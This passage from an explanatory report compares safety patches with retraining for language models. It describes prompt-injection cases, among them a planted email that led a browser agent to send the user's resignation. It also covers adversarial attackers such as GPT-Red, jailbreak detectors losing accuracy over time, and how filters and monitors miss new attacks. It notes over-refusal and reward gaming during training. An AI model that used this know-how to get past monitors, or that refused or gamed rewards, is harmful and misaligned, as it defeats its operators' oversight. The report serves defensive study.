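As with Grok, an instruction about style changed something more important. But the loss was small, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the length limit contradicted another instruction. Anthropic says the limit hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", but gives no separate result for it. So there is direct evidence of a side effect, but only Anthropic's description supports an interaction between the changes. The instruction wasn't a response to an attack, though a security rule that restricts what a model may write could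 have the same effect. LY Corporation's engineers cite an older experiment in which changing one line about the output format altered at least 10% of a model's answers on classification tasks.

Anthropic's investigation also found that one change had hidden a fault in another. On 26 March, the company tried to save computing by deleting the model's old reasoning, just once, from any session idle for over an hour. But a bug caused the software to keep deleting reasoning on every turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. An unrelated change to how the app displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing the version customers used. The company took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

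A safety filter can likewise appear to work well because the model would already refuse many of the requests it catches. Karne found that every monitor caught a larger share of the requests the model would refuse anyway than of the requests it would answer. The ratio ranged from 1.1 to 6.4 on the most mildly worded requests. A filter could therefore score well on a test while adding little protection, and the operator might discover this only after switching to a model that refuses less. Karne recommends judging a filter by how well it catches the harmful requests that the model would otherwise answer.

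Testing every combination of patches soon becomes impractical. Ten rules make 45 pairs, while thirty make 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. Testing just the 435 pairs on 3,000 harmless requests each, roughly the number needed to show that errors are below 0.1%, would take about 1.3 million requests.

Removing one rule at a time, as Anthropic did, takes only thirty tests and shows what each rule contributes while the others are in place. But if two rules stop the same attack, removing either one makes no difference, so both look useless even though removing both would let the attack through. An operator should therefore also test removing rules with the same purpose as a group before dropping any of them.

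### Correction cascades

Software engineers use the term "technical debt" for shortcuts that save time now but make later work harder. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, warn that machine learning systems are especially prone to it. One of their examples is a correction cascade, in which engineers fix a model by training a second model to adjust its results, and perhaps a third to adjust the second's.

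Suppose a model predicts delivery times that are always ten minutes too short. A second model learns to add ten minutes, so customers get accurate predictions. If engineers later fix the first model, the second still adds ten minutes, and the predictions come out ten minutes too long. Sculley and colleagues call this an "improvement deadlock", because improving any one model harms the system as a whole.

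The closest equivalent among AI patches is a classifier that uses the main model's internal numbers, such as the one Anthropic uses to screen Fable 5.1's traffic for cybersecurity. Training the main model further can change what those numbers represent, so the classifier may become less accurate even if the model's answers improve.

Prompt instructions fit the idea more loosely. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI changed Grok 4's system prompt in July 2025 because the model sometimes looked up Musk's opinions when users asked for its own. A later model without that habit would not need the correction, and the correction might make it reluctant to look up Musk's views when a user wanted them. Anthropic's length limit caused similar trouble in older models. The company wrote it for Opus 4.7 but also applied it to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet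 4.6, which did not have the same tendency to write at length. Anthropic now tells its developers to restrict model-specific instructions to the models they were written for.

An input filter that examines only the user's request doesn't depend on anything the main model produces, so it is not part of a cascade in the strict sense. LY Corporation's engineers consider this independence a major advantage of separate filters, because an operator can replace the main model and keep the same safety policy. The filter may still need a new threshold. If the new model refuses more attacks by itself, the operator might be able to let more harmless requests through.

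Sculley and colleagues base their warning on experience with machine learning systems at Google and don't measure how often cascades cause harm. For patches around language models, an improvement deadlock is a plausible risk inferred from how these systems work. Sculley and colleagues also warn about obsolete code left in a system, citing the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because old experimental code ran unexpectedly. The return of Grok's deprecated instructions resembles the Knight Capital case much more than it resembles a cascade.

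Their first remedy for a cascade is to teach the original model the correction directly. For a language model, this means retraining, and the operator then has to retest every patch designed around the old model's behaviour.

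## Retraining the model: steps, time, gains and side effects

Retraining, like building a classifier, starts with a collection of attacks and harmless look-alikes. But a classifier only has to label each request as allowed or blocked, while the main model has to learn what to do next. If a hidden line in an email tells the invoice assistant to pay a stranger, the assistant should ignore that line and still pay the genuine invoices. If it stopped work at every suspicious email, it would resist the attack but couldn't do its job.

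### From attack examples to a release

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind built such examples for Gemini 2.5. The team first generated a wide range of conversations, containing invented private data, in which an assistant used tools such as email and calendars. Automated attackers then wrote many thousands of prompt injections that worked against the model.

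The team also needed a good answer to each attack to use as a training example. It patched the prompt with a warning not to reveal private information, and kept the answers in which the attack failed. It then used a classifier to help discard any answer that didn't carry out the user's original request.

An operator can train on such examples in two main ways. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and training reinforces those that score highly, so nobody has to prepare a good answer in advance. Google used both methods. The operator has to design the scoring carefully, because a model that earns points only for resisting attacks can get them by refusing everything.

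Next, the operator tests the trained model on attacks it hasn't seen. Google trained on email tools and tested on calendar tools, so a good result could not come from learning the quirks of one tool. The operator then looks for regressions, meaning things that worked before the training and fail after it. It needs to test ordinary tasks and harmless questions about sensitive subjects, and to repeat its safety evaluations on unrelated dangers, because the same weights produce all of these answers. Even a long list of tests covers only the faults somebody thought of, as OpenAI found when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

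If a test fails, the operator revises the examples or the scoring and trains again. Once a version passes, the operator can release it to a small share of users first and keep the old checkpoint ready. The operator also has to retest its existing patches with the new model.

### Where the time goes

| Step | What can make it slow | How to shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause | The behaviour may come from a distant part of the training | Keep records of training data and rewards that staff can search |
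| Building examples | Each attack needs a good answer that somebody has checked | Have automated attackers and checkers ready beforehand |
| Training | Large models and large sets of examples | Continue from the current checkpoint |
| Testing for regressions | The tests are broad, and every new attempt needs them again | Automate the tests and run them at the same time |
| Repeating safety evaluations | Some need experts or outside testers | Start them on an early checkpoint, then recheck the final one |
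| Release | A gradual rollout takes time to reveal rare faults | Keep the old checkpoint available, so that a mistake is easy to reverse |

The training run may be one of the shorter steps, at least for a small model. Arif and colleagues estimate that making a less toxic version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 took about a day on four graphics chips. The largest commercial models need far more computing power, and their developers rarely publish how long a safety fix takes to train.

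Finding the cause can take much longer, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal habits and found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. The increase seemed harmless, and OpenAI found the cause only after the habit had worsened in GPT-5.4 a few months later. When training the model for an optional "Nerdy" personality, the company had unknowingly rewarded metaphors about creatures.

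By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but too late to keep the habit out of that version. As a patch until retraining could remove the habit, the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding assistant, telling GPT-5.5 to avoid goblins. OpenAI would presumably have investigated a dangerous weakness much faster, but the same timing problem could arise with any fault that staff understand only after the next training run has begun.

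### Testing the claim of "many months"

Release dates roughly indicate how often a company could put a fix into a model's weights. GPT-5.1 was available in November 2025, and by 15 July 2026 OpenAI had reached GPT-5.6. That is five further versions in about eight months, or one every seven weeks on average. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 12 weeks later. Arif and colleagues' figure of one or two a year may still be right for major versions, but a safety fix can go into a smaller update.

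These intervals don't measure how long a fix takes, because companies can train one version while testing another. A new release every seven weeks may include work that began much earlier. A fix also has to be ready in time for the next training run. Suppose a company releases a version every seven weeks and stops adding training examples five weeks before release. A fix that just meets the deadline reaches users in five weeks, while one that just misses it takes twelve. The average is 8.5 weeks, close to the 60 days in the earlier example of a model misused 200 times a day.

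A company that owns the weights and already has a training system running therefore probably needs less than "many months" to retrain. Several weeks to about three months fits the release dates better, although none of these companies has given a start-to-finish time for a single fix. A fix could still take many months if nobody understands the cause, or if the operator has to build its attack examples and tests from scratch. A firm that rents its model also needs time to retest its own prompts and filters on the vendor's new version.

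### The ChatGPT Atlas update

A company can fix a weakness faster if it retrains the model for one product without waiting for the next general version. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) reports that the company had already released a retrained checkpoint to every user of Atlas, its web browser. Atlas includes an agent that reads pages, clicks and types for the user, so a successful prompt injection could make it do almost anything the user can do in a browser.

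OpenAI trained an automated attacker to look for prompt injections that worked on its agent. The attacker could test a draft attack on a simulation of the agent, read the agent's reasoning and revise the draft before submitting it. In one demonstration, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive, although the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks that had succeeded and strengthened the safeguards around it in the same update.

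Atlas users received a model with new weights, so retraining can be used to respond to a newly discovered class of attack. But OpenAI doesn't say when it found the attacks, how long it trained the new checkpoint or how often the attacks succeeded before and after. The process could have taken days or months. Because OpenAI found the attacks itself, outsiders also have no public report or visible wave of misuse to use as a starting date.

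### Later figures from GPT-Red

Almost seven months later, OpenAI published some results for its general models, but not for Atlas. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduces a model that the company trained to attack its other models and keeps for internal use. The technical paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), explains why collecting past attacks isn't enough. These collections are small, so a model quickly learns the particular attacks in them and remains vulnerable to others.

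GPT-Red trains against several defending models at once. In a typical exercise, a defender works on an ordinary task while GPT-Red is allowed to change one piece of material the defender will read, such as a search result. GPT-Red can try drafts on the defender before submitting one. Automated checks reject attacks that change something a real attacker couldn't reach. GPT-Red earns a reward if its attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its task. Training then updates both models, so each faces a stronger opponent.

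Training the attacker, GPT-Red, used as much computing as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs. Much of that computing happens before anyone finds a particular weakness, and OpenAI can use the finished attacker on more than one model. OpenAI says it began training production models with GPT-Red's predecessors at GPT-5.3, while Wallace and colleagues say it began at GPT-5.2. Either way, OpenAI has made adversarial training a regular part of producing new versions.

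Several of the published results concern "direct" prompt injections, in which the user types an instruction meant to override the operator's. On OpenAI's hardest test of this kind, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. GPT-Red's own direct injections succeeded 0.05% of the time. That low rate is partly expected, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. One class of direct injection that had worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 still succeeded in up to 10% of attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol.

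GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 97% on several tests of injections hidden in web pages and developer tools, which is the closest figure to the Atlas case. OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of adversarial training from the effects of other differences between model versions in any of these comparisons.

### What adversarial training added to Gemini

Google's study shows in more detail how uneven the gains can be. Shi and colleagues used three automated methods to attack Gemini 2.0 and the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5, with no defences outside the model. An attack succeeded if the model passed a fictional user's passport number to the attacker.

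| Tool and attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report that training reduced the average attack success rate by about 47%. The table shows that these are percentage points, since the rate fell from 89% to 42%. Training nearly stopped the Beam Search attacks, which use strings of random-looking text, but was much less effective against the other two methods, which use ordinary language. An attacker who could choose the best method for the calendar tool would still have succeeded 94.6% of the time.

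Google might have missed this if it had only reused old attacks. On 1,799 prompts containing injections written for Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. The higher rates in the table come from attacks that Google developed against Gemini 2.5. An operator that tests a retrained model only on its original attacks could therefore greatly overestimate the improvement.

The outside defence in Google's comparison was the same kind of warning that had helped to produce the training examples, placed after the retrieved material, just before the model answered. The warning cut the success rate of TAP attacks on the calendar tool to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0. With the same warning, the rate on the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5 was 6.2%, about two-fifths lower, although some of that gain may come from other differences between the two models.

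In this test the warning helped far more than the training. But telling a model not to reveal private information is a problem if users sometimes want it to share their details, for example with a hotel. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the warning suits their simple test, where the attacker needs only one extra action, and that it might work less well against longer attacks.

Shi and colleagues found no noticeable loss in ordinary performance. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the adversarial training matched other leading models at the time, scoring 1392 on LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers. This is reassuring, but they could have missed a small loss because the comparison is with competitors, not with the same model without the training. They cite earlier studies that found small but noticeable losses after adversarial training.

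Anthropic has also tested its models in its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, with and without safeguards outside the models. The company trained Claude Opus 4.5 with reinforcement learning on prompt injections in simulated web pages. An automated attacker then had 100 attempts in each test environment.

| Attack success rate | Model alone | With old safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
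| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Without outside safeguards, Opus 4.5 was clearly the hardest to attack, while Sonnet 4.5 was no better than its predecessor. Improving the safeguards made a bigger difference than switching between any two of these models. Attacks still succeeded least often against Opus 4.5 with the improved safeguards, so a better model helps even behind a good filter. Opus is Anthropic's larger type of model, so its advantage may not come only from training against injections.

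### A learned prefix as a middle option

Arif and colleagues' learned prefix is a middle option between a written instruction and retraining, because it has to be trained but the operator can remove it at any time. The file is 4.71 megabytes, compared with about 13 gigabytes for a full 7-billion-parameter model. Its small size would help a vendor whose customers run the model on their own machines.

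Arif and colleagues trained the toxicity prefix in about 1.7 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip working for an hour). The safer version of Llama 2 that the prefix imitated took roughly 96 GPU-hours to train, so they calculate that the prefix needed 56 times less training time. An operator that first has to make the safer model still needs those 96 GPU-hours.

Much of the saving comes from using 1,079 examples instead of 24,576. Arif and colleagues used the same 1,079 examples to train LoRA, a common method that adds a small number of trainable weights inside the model, and this took 2.32 hours. Training the prefix was only about 27% faster. LoRA reduced toxicity by 73%, compared with 69% for the prefix, but it slowed the model's responses by 24%, while the prefix slowed them by 2.5%.

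The prefix worked well against toxic language. The toxic rate below is the share of difficult prompts for which the model produced at least one toxic continuation in several tries. MMLU tests general knowledge across 57 subjects.

| Model | Toxic rate before | With prefix | MMLU before | With prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5% | 18.3% | 45.7% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.8% | 23.3% | 66.0% | 65.9% |
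| Aya-23-8B | 88.3% | 1.7% | 49.4% | 44.0% |

Aya-23 had the largest reduction in toxicity and also lost the most general knowledge. The two Llama models kept nearly all of theirs.

A second prefix, for refusing harmful requests, reduced the attack success rate on three models from about 70% to zero, while a written instruction left it between 28% and 57%. However, Arif and colleagues had first made the models unusually compliant, and they used the same automated judge to select the prefix's training examples and to grade the models' answers, which makes the result less impressive. They give general knowledge scores only for the toxicity prefix. The refusal prefix might also have made the models refuse harmless requests.

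An operator with several problems to fix would want to combine prefixes. Arif and colleagues tested this on Llama 2, adding a prefix for gender bias and then one for harmful requests. They tried continuing to train a single prefix on each new problem, stacking a new prefix on the old ones, and averaging separately trained prefixes. The first two methods included "replay", which mixes examples of old problems into the new training.

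| Method | Toxic rate after two problems | Toxic rate after three | Harmful requests handled safely after three |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prefix | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| One prefix, trained further | 58% | 85% | 94% |
| Stacked prefixes | 83% | 93% | 100% |
| Averaged prefixes | 100% | 99% | 8% |

With the toxicity prefix alone, the toxic rate in this test was 43%. Every method of combining it with the other prefixes lost much of that improvement, and averaging was useless. Arif and colleagues conclude that simply joining prefixes end to end makes them work together, but the stacking results contradict this. Their comparison leaves out a prefix trained on all three problems at once, which would be closer to Sangfor's practice of retraining its classifier on all its old data each time. That practice preserved earlier fixes much better.

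For now, a learned prefix looks most useful for one well-defined problem that a safer model already handles.

### Habits that spread and refusals that increase

An operator can put a filter in front of one product without affecting the others. Training is harder to confine, as ChatGPT's mentions of goblins show. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward for this personality was higher for answers containing creature words than for other answers to the same problem.

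OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, but during training, mentions of creatures rose at nearly the same relative rate when it was off. OpenAI believes that some of the model's answers then became examples for later supervised fine-tuning, which made the habit stronger. The effects of a safety reward could spread in the same way. If an operator rewards the invoice assistant for treating payment instructions in emails as suspect, the assistant might also start treating its own user's instructions that way.

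Over-refusal is the most obvious form of this problem. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for it with specially designed tasks and reports no decline on them or in the model's normal abilities, but it gives no figures for the over-refusal tests. GPT-Red's training guards against over-refusal by rewarding defenders for completing their original task, a safeguard that training on refusals alone lacks.

### Fixes that later training undoes

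Training a model again can also undo a fix in its weights. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied services that let customers fine-tune a company's model on their own data. They trained two open models on sets of 100 to 1,000 harmful examples, then measured how often each responded safely to new harmful requests. After training on 100 examples, Llama-3.1-8B responded safely 18% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B 3% of the time.

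Mixing harmful examples into ordinary training data did similar damage. Li and colleagues combined 500 harmful examples with data for summarising conversations, writing database queries or solving maths problems. After training, between 1% and 20% of answers were safe, depending on the model and the task. These results apply to customers who include harmful examples, deliberately or by accident. They don't show that training on clean business data would cause a comparable loss of safety.

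Running the company's full safety training again for every customer would be slow, so several methods instead add a prepared correction to the customer's version of the weights. The correction has to be strong enough to remove harmful behaviour, but too strong a correction can damage the task the customer paid for. The right strength also depends on how much training the customer did. One method, RESTA, restored safe answers to 99% in Llama after training on 100 harmful examples, but only to 15% after training on a different set of 500.

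Li and colleagues' method, TRACE, imitates the damage by training a copy of the model on a mixture of harmful and ordinary examples, one small step at a time. After each step, it adjusts a separate set of weights, the correction, so that the damaged copy refuses harmful requests again and still does its ordinary tasks. The correction has therefore worked on both mildly and severely damaged versions. Li and colleagues call it a "safety patch", but it changes the main model's weights, so it belongs with retraining here.

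The company trains this correction once for each base model and can then add it to any customer's version in about half a second. In the tests, it raised the share of safe answers to at least 94% and changed the customers' task scores by no more than 1.7 percentage points. The tasks were the same three as before. They contain few sensitive questions, so the scores wouldn't show whether the model had started refusing harmless ones.

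A company that offers fine-tuning would need to run its safety evaluations on each customer's finished model, because a good result on the base model is weak evidence of how safe the model will be after further training. It would need to do the same for its own updates. If it keeps every attack that led to a fix as a permanent test, it can at least find out before release whether a later version has lost that fix.

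## How well each kind of fix holds when attacks change

Old attacks are useful for testing a fix, but attackers can switch to new ones at any time. An operator choosing between a patch and retraining would therefore want to know which lasts longer. Nobody seems to have tracked both kinds of fix for the same weakness over time. The available evidence suggests that how long a fix lasts depends more on what it blocks than on whether it is in a filter or in the model's weights.

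### Wording, technique and outcome

Suppose hidden text in an email has told the invoice assistant to pay a stranger. The operator could respond at three levels:

| What the fix blocks | Example | What the attacker has to change |
|---|---|---|
| One wording | Emails containing the reported sentence | A few words |
| One technique | Any payment instruction hidden in an email | The way of diverting the assistant |
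| One harmful outcome | Payments to accounts that aren't on the approved list | The goal of the attack |

A block on one wording fails soonest because an attacker can reword a sentence in seconds. A block on the technique lasts longer because the attacker has to find another way to divert the assistant, which takes skill or luck. A block on the outcome lasts longest because an attacker who wants money in their own account would have to give up that goal to avoid the block.

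Blocking an outcome works best when there is an exact test, such as checking whether an account is on the approved list. Dangerous chemistry advice has no such test, so a filter has to classify answers by their meaning, and attackers can try to disguise the answer as well as the request.

Both patches and retraining can work at any of these levels. Peng and colleagues' fine-tuned classifier still stopped most altered attacks, while the retrained Gemini 2.5 resisted most old injections but remained vulnerable to many new ones. The tests differ too much to show which kind of fix is better, but the Gemini result shows that retraining can also go out of date. Retraining may have an advantage when an attacker disguises a request, because a small filter might not be able to interpret text that the main model can.

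### Ten months of jailbreaks

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless requests came from WildChat, the collection that Peng and colleagues also used.

The jailbreaks included 3,000 from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted and voted on them. Piet and colleagues used archived copies of the site to estimate each jailbreak's popularity on a given day. They then drew ten a day at random, simulating an equal mix of users who pick popular jailbreaks and users who pick those gaining votes fastest. The other 900 came from a collection from forums such as Reddit and Discord, which the team sorted largely by hand. Most of the jailbreaks were reusable templates, so the team added a different harmful request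 to each copy.

Piet and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter detector on the first month of data and then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They explain that developers were training their models to resist known jailbreaks, so the ones that still worked were increasingly different. If so, retraining the main model can make a filter outdated sooner, by pushing attackers towards prompts unlike those the filter was trained on.

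The team also retrained the detector every week. With both versions set to a false positive rate of 0.1%, the unchanged detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period and the retrained one caught 99.7%. On the example service with 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, the unchanged detector would miss about 42 attacks a day and the retrained one 3. Either version would wrongly block about 10,000 harmless requests a day. In the last month of data, a detector retrained monthly did as well as the one retrained weekly, while the unchanged detector's catch rate had fallen to 94.5%.

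Each week the current detector labelled the incoming requests, and the next version trained on those labels as if they were correct, so nobody had to label the new examples by hand. This can work while attacks change slowly, because the detector still recognises most of them. Piet and colleagues tested the limits of the method by starting with one week of human-labelled data instead of a month. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught at a false positive rate of 0.3%.

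| Retraining | With human labels | With the detector's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 99.8% | 97.3% |
| Monthly | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| Every two months | 99.6% | 95.5% |

Without any retraining, the detector caught 95.5%, so retraining it every two months on its own labels did not help. With accurate labels, the retraining interval made almost no difference. When the team allowed a false positive rate of 1%, weekly retraining on the detector's own labels slightly lowered the share it caught, from 98.0% to 97.5%, probably because some of those labels were wrong. An operator that automates its updates should still have people check a sample of the labels.

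Smaller detectors also performed worse when attacks changed. Without retraining, one about a third of the size caught 93.5% of jailbreaks, while the larger one caught 98.0%, both at a false positive rate of 1%. Weekly retraining with human labels raised the smaller detector's catch rate to 99.7%. An operator can therefore save computing with a smaller detector, but only if it keeps supplying good labels.

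These results probably overstate how well retraining works. The 3,000 jailbreaks from JailbreakChat were copies of only 76 templates, so each template appeared about 40 times on average, with different harmful requests attached. Once a template had been around for a week or two, the retrained detector would usually have seen it before, so the experiment mostly measures how quickly a detector can learn jailbreaks that many people copy. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or didn't try to get around it. That is reasonable for people copying prompts from a website in 2023, but not for someone determined to beat a particular company's filter.

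### Attacks unlike anything in the training data

Piet and colleagues then tried two automated attack methods that were not in their data. The regularly retrained detector caught only 10% of the attacks that drew a harmful answer with one method, and 14% with the other. The gradual loss of about 5 percentage points in nine months is a poor guide to how a detector will perform against a new technique, because it can fail from the first day.

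The team built a second monitor that detects jailbreaks by their effect instead of their wording. When the model gives a harmful answer, the monitor separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request, combines it with ten other harmful requests and sends the combined prompts to a small language model. If the answers cover at least five categories of harm, the monitor classifies the suspected text as a jailbreak.

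This monitor caught 51% and 79% of the successful attacks from the two new methods. It was less accurate on the 2023 jailbreaks, catching 95.9% of those that had produced harmful answers, but its performance stayed constant over the ten months. The comparison is good evidence that a defence based on outcomes holds up better against new techniques. The monitor still missed about half the attacks from one method, mostly because the software couldn't separate the jailbreak from the request when part of the text was nonsense.

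The monitor also can't begin until the model has produced a harmful answer, so it is better at finding new jailbreaks than at preventing their first use. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert analysts, who can then add the new attacks to the detector's training data. The monitor found three-quarters of the successful jailbreaks that the detector had missed, which would help an operator discover a weakness before anyone reports it.

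In tests from 2025 and 2026, attackers who could adapt to a defence usually got some attacks past both outside filters and safety training, but they succeeded much less often against the best-defended systems.

### Vassilev's impossibility argument

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The argument builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent, finite set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The peer-reviewed journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026.

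Vassilev assumes that the operator has a policy defining which prompts to block. He represents all the operator's guardrails as a "checker", a computation that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and the checker can verify a proof of it. He first considers an ideal system with unlimited computing power and no limit on prompt length. Such a system has infinitely many prompts to block, because anyone can lengthen a harmful prompt by adding harmless words. His central theorem is that no checker can verify every true statement about these prompts.

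The proof in the 2025 preprint follows a version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. It concerns the statement that every program that can print a certain prompt is longer than some large number of characters, say a million. There are only finitely many shorter programs, and each prints at most one prompt, so the statement must be true of infinitely many prompts. If the checker could prove it for one of them, someone could write a short program that searches through all possible proofs, finds that one and prints the prompt. This would contradict the proven statement that no short program can print it. So the checker can never prove the statement for any prompt, even where it is true.

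A second theorem extends the result to real models, which accept prompts of limited length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, but far too large for anyone to test every one. Vassilev concludes from the two theorems that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the proof in the preprint. The checker fails to prove a statement about the length of computer programs, but a filter can block a prompt without such a proof. The prompts in the proof are, by definition, ones that the policy already blocks. The conclusion also has simple counterexamples. A filter that refuses every request is a finite rule, and no prompt gets past it. If the payment software enforces its approved list correctly, no wording can make it pay an account that isn't on the list. To exclude the first example, a theorem would have to require the system to remain useful,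 for instance by answering all harmless requests, and Vassilev's proof has no such condition.

Nobody seems to have published a detailed criticism of the theorem. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reports the conclusion without criticism.

Vassilev could still be right, because he also gives a strong practical argument that doesn't depend on Gödel. Language is ambiguous, so a request to explain how people break banks' encryption could come from a student or a thief. Similarly, some of the biology questions that Fable 5 blocks could come from a drug company or an attacker.

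*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) sets out the trade-off more carefully. In its thought experiment, an AI assistant submits programs to a gatekeeper, which must decide from the code whether to run them. One program searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. Mathematicians believe no such number exists but haven't proved it, so nobody can currently certify the program as safe.

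Pérez-Acle proves that no set of checkable rules can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones. A checker can avoid approving anything unsafe, but only by rejecting some safe programs, much as Anthropic's safety margin blocks some harmless requests. The theorem concerns the worst case and gives no probability of harm. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficult cases were rare unless someone had constructed them deliberately, as an attacker might.

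### The cost of finding the next attack

Even if some prompt always gets through, how hard it is to find matters a great deal. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts a day will take about a quarter of an hour on average to succeed if one attempt in ten works, and nearly three years if one in a million does. Vassilev's conclusion applies equally to both systems, but most operators would much prefer the second. However, once an attacker succeeds, they can publish the prompt, and everyone else can then use it without having to search for it.

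Vassilev's argument also gives no reason to prefer either kind of fix, because his definition of guardrails covers classifiers, approval steps and "alignment tuning", meaning training that shapes the model's behaviour. In its June 2026 announcement of the proof, NIST quotes him as saying that an operator probably can't patch a language model and "expect to be OK forever". By his reasoning, the same is true of retraining.

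Vassilev recommends that testers search constantly for new adversarial prompts, that operators keep updating their guardrails against what the testers find, and that systems limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. This is sensible advice, but the theorem doesn't show that it will work. Vassilev argues only that a prompt that beat the old rules may fail against the new ones. Piet and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence for regular updates, at least against attacks that many people copy. Nancy Wang, the technology chief of the password company 1Password, told Help Net Security that companies should run adversarial tests automatically whenever they change a model, a prompt or an agent's settings.

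Patches suit constant updating better, because most operators can replace a filter more often than a model. Piet and colleagues give this as their reason for using a separate detector, though they don't measure how long retraining the main model takes. The difference in speed may not matter much while attacks change gradually. At the average rate in their data, an unchanged detector would lose about 1 percentage point in seven weeks, roughly the recent interval between OpenAI's model versions. The difference matters much more when a new technique appears and the existing defence stops only a small share of the attacks. Seven weeks would then be a long time to wait for a new model, even if it resisted the technique better than any filter could.

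## Deciding whether to keep, replace or remove a patch

Frequent updates can keep filters useful against new attacks, but they also leave the operator with a growing number of filters. A new model version may make some of these patches unnecessary and others too strict. The operator can tell which only if it knows why it added each patch and how to test it.

### A register of patches

The operator can keep this information in a register with one entry per patch. This invented entry is for a filter on the invoice assistant:

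| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Weakness | P-14: hidden text in emails gets the assistant to change a supplier's bank details |
| Severity | High, because payments could go to a stranger |
| Owner | A named person in the payments team |
| Date and model | 3 March, model version 4 |
| Patch | Email classifier that blocks scores above 0.80 |
| Test cases | 300 attacks and 3,000 harmless supplier emails |
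| Measured false positives | 0.2% of harmless supplier emails |
| Cost | $1,500 a day |
| Condition for removal | The model resists the attacks without the patch |
| Next review | 1 December, or the next model version if that comes sooner |

OWASP recommends much of this for virtual patches. It tells security teams to record each weakness in their usual ticket system with an identifier, its severity and the affected software versions, and to keep the text of the attack for later tests. It also recommends checking periodically whether old patches can be removed. The named owner, measured false positive rate and fixed review date are additions to that advice. They make sense for AI patches because a filter's error rate can change whenever the model or the traffic does. Without an owner, a patch may stay in place indefinitely, because anyone who removes it risks being blamed for the next attack.

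OWASP also advises running reports on how often each patch triggers, though these need careful reading. A filter that hasn't blocked anything for three months may be useless, or it may have led attackers to give up. A filter that triggers every day may be blocking only real suppliers.

### What companies publish about removing patches

Anthropic publishes the main system prompts for its Claude apps, which gives outsiders a rare view of a company adding and removing patches. For example, Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the full text, dated 1 September. Outsiders usually still have to guess why a line changed, and the archive leaves out some instructions. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about its tool for ending conversations, the model described detailed rules that do not appear in the published prompt (*Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce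 song lyrics*, 2026).

Some patches have an obvious condition for removal. The system prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current president, because the model would otherwise deny it. Willison (2026) notes in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that Anthropic dropped the statement for Opus 4.7, which had reliable knowledge up to January 2026.

Training can also make an instruction unnecessary. Breunig (2025), in *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions*, found that Anthropic had removed all of Claude 3.7's "hot-fixes", short instructions aimed at known mistakes, from the prompt for Claude 4.0. The new model could still count the Rs in "strawberry", a question models used to get wrong. Breunig concludes that Anthropic had almost certainly trained the corrections into the model. This is likely, but Breunig inferred it from outside the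 company.

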